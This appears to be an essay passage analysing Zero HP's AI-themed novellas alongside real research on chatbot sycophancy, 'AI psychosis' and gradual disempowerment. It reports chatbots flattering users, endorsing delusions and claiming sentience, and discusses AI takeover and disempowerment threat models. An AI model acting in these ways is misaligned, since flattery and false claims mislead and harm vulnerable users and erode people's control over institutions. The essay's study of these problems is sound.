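The novella does explain Galatea's manner, through a white paper by Acton Sprague, who ran the company. Sprague writes that earlier programs only imitated arousal and proposes to build a capacity for it into the network. Much of the paper comes almost word for word from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay "Sexual Perversion" (1969), in which he argues that in mutual desire each person is aroused by the other's arousal. A machine built on this plan would want people to desire it, and seducing them would be part of its goal. The narrator warns that every surviving copy of the paper is probably fake, so this explanation is doubtful. Still, it makes Galatea more plausible than the insect, because people designed her to have something like human desires and trained her on human behavior.

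### A story about men

The novella can also be read with hardly any reference to AI. Tarnmoor considers male desire its central concern. In his view, the narrator looks for a desire for another person and finds only a desire for that person's desire, which leads to an endless regress. Tarnmoor finds the same pattern in Stendhal and Proust, so it does not depend on robots. He grants that the story's portrait of female sexuality is not entirely false, "though it sees women as entirely false". One reader commented on the blog that the story's connections to real misogyny and religion were more disturbing than the mutations.

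Much in the text supports this. The narrator's robot has sliders for neediness and other traits, and her manufacturer claims that the settings cover all female behavior. After Sophia dies, he plans to train a program on her old posts to see whether it can give him closure. He does admit that while courting her he thought only about how she made him feel, so the story presents at least some of his faults as faults. The virus is harder to defend. It disfigures men but leaves infected women beautiful and eager, so that they can spread it. Azathoth wished for this and Galatea's goal didn't require it, but the plot makes it come true, and it repeats a very old fantasy about dangerous women.

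This reading accounts for more of the novella than the one about AI, which mainly explains the plot. The two readings are compatible because Galatea's goal is to give men what they want, so she can be no better than their wishes. Tarnmoor describes Zero HP's public view of sex as fatalistic, meaning that male desire can be placated but not reasoned with. If that were right, men's intelligence would also serve a fixed goal, and the orthogonality thesis would apply to Galatea's customers as well as to her.

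### "AI psychosis" in the story and since

In the novella, people with AI psychosis have nightmares about floating in an abyss and believe their real bodies have extra limbs. Many also remember a friend or relative who appears in no records. One father writes that his daughter has vanished from every database. His therapists show him logs in which he never mentions her, and he says the logs are forgeries.

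Regulators respond by requiring a certificate of humanity for open-ended conversations. Companies comply by hiring cheap call-center workers to say whatever the software prompts. The certificate is another proxy, since it shows that a person is present but not that they are deciding what to say.

In 2025, the press took up the phrase "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis, for people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had raised the possibility in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. One suspected cause is flattery, because a chatbot that tries to please its users can end up agreeing with their delusions.

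In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. The update had been out for a few days. According to the company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but trials with ordinary users looked good, and OpenAI released the update.

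Users may well prefer a flatterer. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot, flattery made people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Unlike Pygmalion, which makes money because satisfied users leave, a chatbot company could profit from satisfied users coming back, so its ratings and revenue could rise even as it did harm.

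Delusions are harder to study directly. Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, put eight models through 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user became more and more deluded. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help. Jared Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined about 390,000 real messages from the conversations of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, the study cannot show how common such cases are.

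OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate does not measure how many ChatGPT made worse.

The story anticipated the name and the general idea, but its illness works differently. Chatbots mostly build on what users tell them, so the delusions vary from person to person. Galatea's users all develop the same few delusions, and the father insists he never spoke to her about his daughter. The story suggests he could be right, because the system behind everyone's lenses can hide whole buildings and might be able to hide a child.

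## States, platforms and crowds that act like single minds

In "God-Shaped Hole", a system called Allegory draws the world people see through their lenses and steers them through it. Human eyes move in quick jumps and take in almost nothing during a jump. Allegory turns the picture slightly during these jumps, and the walker corrects without noticing, so a route full of corners feels like a straight line. Qi Sun and colleagues demonstrated a modest version in virtual-reality headsets in 2018, letting people explore a large virtual space inside a small room.

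People have good reasons to use Allegory. On the narrator's walk to the train, busy roads look like rivers with rocks and rapids, and he feels no urge to step into the traffic. When he later has to manage without his lenses, he can't find food or pay for it, and he walks into a pole because he expects his legs to turn by themselves.

### How Allegory hides a building

In the novella, the Augmented Reality Mediation Ownership Rights Act requires some safety layers of the picture to stay on. This makes sense, since a user who could delete the river might walk under a truck. Carl mentions the act just before he shows his followers the metal cube that no setting reveals, and he seems to think the two are connected. If they are, a rule that protects people from traffic also let someone hide things from them.

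Carl has photographed the cube with an antique camera, but anyone who looks at the print through lenses sees an empty field. He has also switched off the steering, and he tests whether it still affects him. He marks the spot where he is standing, throws a rock that bounces off the cube, walks ten paces in what he takes to be the same direction and drops a second marker. When he goes back to the first marker and throws a rock towards the second, it flies on without hitting anything. He has to turn thirty degrees to the left before a rock bounces again. Allegory has bent his path by thirty degrees, which moved him about five paces sideways over the ten he walked.

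In his next recording, Carl and a volunteer called Phil stand at the top of a tall building, where Carl sees a wall and Phil sees a door with a skybridge behind it. Phil walks out onto what looks to Carl like thin air. The two men are in different groups of an A/B test, in which a company gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. Companies routinely run such tests, partly to limit the damage if a new version fails. When Carl takes off his lenses, he can see the door, but it won't open for him.

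Allegory normally puts people who know each other in the same group, which is sensible because friends couldn't easily meet on a bridge that only one of them could see. It also means that the people most likely to compare what they see will find no differences. Carl and Phil needed several months to trick the system into putting them in different groups.

Suppose a fire broke out and a man in Carl's group died beside that door. The team running the test could truthfully say it was studying foot traffic, and the team that sorts users could truthfully say it was keeping friends together. The door would have opened for the people on its list. Nobody would have decided to hide the way out from him. Real legal systems often deal with such cases by making the company pay, whichever employee was at fault, but somebody first has to find out that there was a bridge.

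The cube is harder to explain as an accident, since even the photograph of it is altered. Carl asks what "they" are hiding, then who "they" are, and admits that he doesn't know. He defines a conspiracy as "just people with power working together", and people do sometimes conceal things deliberately.

Users hide the city's squalor themselves. After fleeing the temple, the narrator sees dirty gray boxes and streets full of trash, which he and everyone else had covered with forests and castles of their own choosing. He calls this "a layer of democratized denial". This layer probably also keeps the streets dirty, because people don't complain about trash they can't see. One reader fairly objected on the blog that the story should have shown specific scenes of deprivation instead of having the narrator explain this.

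He also sees a man wandering in the road whose black rectangular makeup confuses image recognition. Nobody notices the man, because "what is invisible to computers is invisible to man". The cult's temple has strange shapes and colors that confuse drones in the same way. Allegory therefore hides the cult, even if nobody who runs the platform has heard of the cult.

### Implants, outlaws and a battle

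The implants in "Don't Make Me Think" change what people want, whereas Allegory changes what they see. Tarnmoor recounts in Athwart that an implant can make a brick of mealworms taste like a different three-star meal with every bite. At school it immediately rewards finished work and punishes petty rule-breaking. A child raised this way would have trouble telling what he likes from what the implant has rewarded him for liking. Because the implants also read minds, every citizen becomes an informer and an enforcer, whether or not he means to.

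The outlaws' trade in pleasure programs may well help the authorities, as the protagonist suspects. Customers absorbed in pleasure are unlikely to revolt, and the people most likely to revolt have gathered in one mountain fortress. The outlaws also control their customers by the same method that they themselves fled. Tarnmoor argues that the outlaws are no freer than the citizens, because they too can imagine no motive except pleasure and pain.

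When a rival gang attacks the fortress, the protagonist, now called Branch, takes command. He directs his men through their implants as a player directs units in a strategy game. They seem ready to die for him because each man has let his implant override his instinct to save himself. They agreed to this because everyone's odds are better if nobody can run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fighter has a 90% chance of surviving if everyone holds the wall and a 40% chance if everyone runs. A man who runs while the others hold has a 95% chance, and a man who holds while the others run has a 10% chance. Each man is safer running whatever the others do, so they all run, and each has a 40% chance. Promising to stay doesn't help, because every man has the same reason to break his promise once the shooting starts. This is a commitment problem, in which people would gain by binding themselves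 but have no way to do it. The implants give the fighters a way to bind themselves to hold the wall, which raises each man's chance to 90%.

The permission is dangerous because it also covers orders that are bad for the man who gave it. Branch can decide on his own whom to sacrifice, and a man he chooses can no longer withdraw his permission. Armies have often punished desertion severely for the same reason the outlaws use implants. But the threat of desertion also restrains bad commanders, and Branch faces no such threat.

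Tarnmoor concludes that there is no real loyalty in this world, only the kind of selfish bargain Thomas Hobbes described, in which people submit to a ruler for their own safety. That may be too strict, since plenty of real loyalty begins as a bargain. But Branch's men can't leave, so their obedience doesn't show whether they would choose to stay. He mistakes it for loyalty, which helps explain why his command doesn't save him.

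A demonic spirit also leaps from implant to implant, personifying the novella's idea of control much as the client does in "The Gig Economy". "God-Shaped Hole" has a version without a demon. Sophia, who belongs to a different cult, describes the Colony, a cult modeled on an insect hive whose members see through everyone's eyes at once and obey the results of instant votes. She learned this from someone she follows online. If her description is right, the Colony is at least easier to understand than Allegory, because its members know they have joined a collective and how it decides.

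### Moloch, shoggoths and gradual disempowerment

Branch's men have the same problem as the fish farmers in Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. They soon copy him, and the lake ends up as dirty as before.

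Alexander argues more generally that when competition rewards one thing, competitors give up whatever else they can trade for it, and those who refuse fall behind. The farmers all wanted a clean lake, but the market didn't pay them for it. He calls this process Moloch, a name he takes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and that originally belonged to a god to whom people sacrificed children.

Alexander also describes a trap that doesn't involve profit. In an imaginary country, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or who fails to punish a refuser. Every citizen could hate this rule and still obey it for fear of the others. The state in "Don't Make Me Think" is similar but harder to escape, because an implant could expose the first person who thought of resisting, while Alexander's citizens could plot in secret to stop on the same day.

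Moloch explains less about Allegory, which has no obvious competitor. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi offer a better comparison. They start from an internet joke that depicts an AI language model as one of H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths behind a human mask and a smiley face, implying that the model may one day turn on its makers, as the shoggoths did. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, accepts the picture but argues that language models are the newest in a family of monsters that includes markets, bureaucracies and even democracies.

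All of these condense more knowledge than any person could hold. Markets condense it into prices, officials reduce complicated lives to categories, and opinion polls reduce the views of a whole country to a few percentages. Large societies could hardly function otherwise. But each summary loses detail, and people notice this when they lose a job or end up in the wrong category. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi adds that the older monsters take in what people have thought, as language models do, but also "actually run on human beings".

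This account emphasizes how useful the monsters are, which the novellas mostly leave in the background. People put up with Allegory because it gets them to the train. Farrell also denies that any of these systems is intelligent or can make choices, and he expects language models to change markets and bureaucracies rather than overthrow them. That was easier to argue in 2023, when the models mostly answered questions, than it is now that they plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

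In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people, however imperfectly, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI ever rebelled. People could still vote, but companies that no longer needed workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and governments that relied on those companies for taxes might listen to them before voters.

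Being needed seems to protect people only as long as they can refuse, and soldiers are the clearest case. A government that orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but it wouldn't have that worry with machines built to obey. The novellas suggest that a government could get the same obedience without replacing anyone. Branch's men do their own fighting but can't refuse, and the call-center workers who supply Allegory's certificates of humanity say whatever the software prompts.

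Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the forum LessWrong that he doubted this kind of drift would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its owner intends. He worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. He may have doubted the drift because an owner with a reliable AI adviser could ask whether he was losing control and what to do about it. Yet the fish farmers already know what is happening to their lake, and a better adviser might tell each of them to switch off his filter. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether AI would help people make and enforce agreements.

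### Does a crowd have goals of its own?

Writers can easily slip into describing a market or a state as though it wanted something, and the word "egregore" makes this more likely. Farrell compares the mistake to believing in a Ouija board, on which several people rest their fingers on a pointer that seems to spell out messages from a spirit. Blindfolding the players and turning the board around makes the messages nonsense, because the players were unknowingly spelling them out.

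Sometimes, though, it is useful to say that a collective has a goal. One test is to disturb it and see whether it returns to its course. Suppose a new manager at Pygmalion, the robot service that profits from frustration, decided to satisfy its users. Revenue would fall, and the investors would probably replace him with someone who restored the old policy. If we say that the company pursues revenue, we can predict this without knowing who the manager is. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described something similar in 2021 as "robust agent-agnostic processes", which produce much the same result even if different people take part.

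Other patterns fail the test. Four fifths of Allegory's users choose among the ten most popular ways of redrawing the world, and the narrator finds it odd that everyone picks the same few. But if the enchanted forest theme vanished, its users would probably move to another, and nothing would push them back, so we need not suppose that the crowd wants a forest.

A system can pass the test even if its goal is someone else's. A thermostat would pass, for example, but a person chose the temperature. Allegory keeps Carl away from the cube even with the steering off, most likely because someone wants him kept away. Pygmalion takes a cut of every tip, and Acton Sprague, who ran the company, is a trillionaire by the time the narrator tells his story. Calling Pygmalion an egregore explains why removing Sprague might change little, but he still has the money, and a court could make him give some of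 it back.

The British Post Office shows how both descriptions can be true. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches, using evidence from faulty accounting software. The prosecutions continued as managers came and went, so it is fair to say that the institution was protecting its software. But a public inquiry found in 2025 that some employees, including senior ones, had known or should have known that the software could make mistakes, and blaming only "the system" would have excused them.

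"Don't Make Me Think" has a good example of the same evasion. When Romero examines his conscience after Branch's death, he recalls that "he let Branch believe it was fate". In Borges's version, the chief plans the hero's rise, which also looks like destiny. A man is unlikely to look for the person directing him if he believes that fate or an egregore is in control.

### Whether there is any way out

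Tarnmoor thinks the novellas' effect is "to transfix the reader" and then leave him relieved, as if a basilisk, the legendary serpent with a deadly stare, had looked away. He attributes this to Zero HP's horror at his own powerlessness, and suspects that the fiction can't get much better without a positive idea of what a human being is, one for which people would make real sacrifices. He suggests Christianity, which has the advantage that people have already shown they can believe in it.

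Zero HP is less resigned outside his fiction. He told the magazine Countere that he wants to create "a new history, a new aesthetic, and a new religion", and that a blockchain social network that nobody could censor might change the world very quickly. His own novella gives reason to doubt this, because its outlaws also rely on technology that the authorities supposedly don't control. Tarnmoor compares him to a programmer trying to debug civilization, and asks who could stand outside civilization to restart it.

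Zero HP says that staying human among these machines partly means "embracing horror". The phrase could be an excuse for doing nothing, but it could also mean looking at what a system hides before deciding what to do about it. Carl's habit of taking off his lenses in public fits the second meaning. It is unpleasant, but it reveals the cube and the door to the bridge.

A farmer who understands why the lake is dirty still can't clean it alone. He needs an agreement that the others will keep. Zero HP's characters are bad at making such agreements without giving up their freedom. They join a cult that eats its members, or a gang whose men can't run away. Carl's audience comes closest to an exception, because they can stop whenever they like. He asks them to take off their lenses in random places and send him proof of anything hidden.
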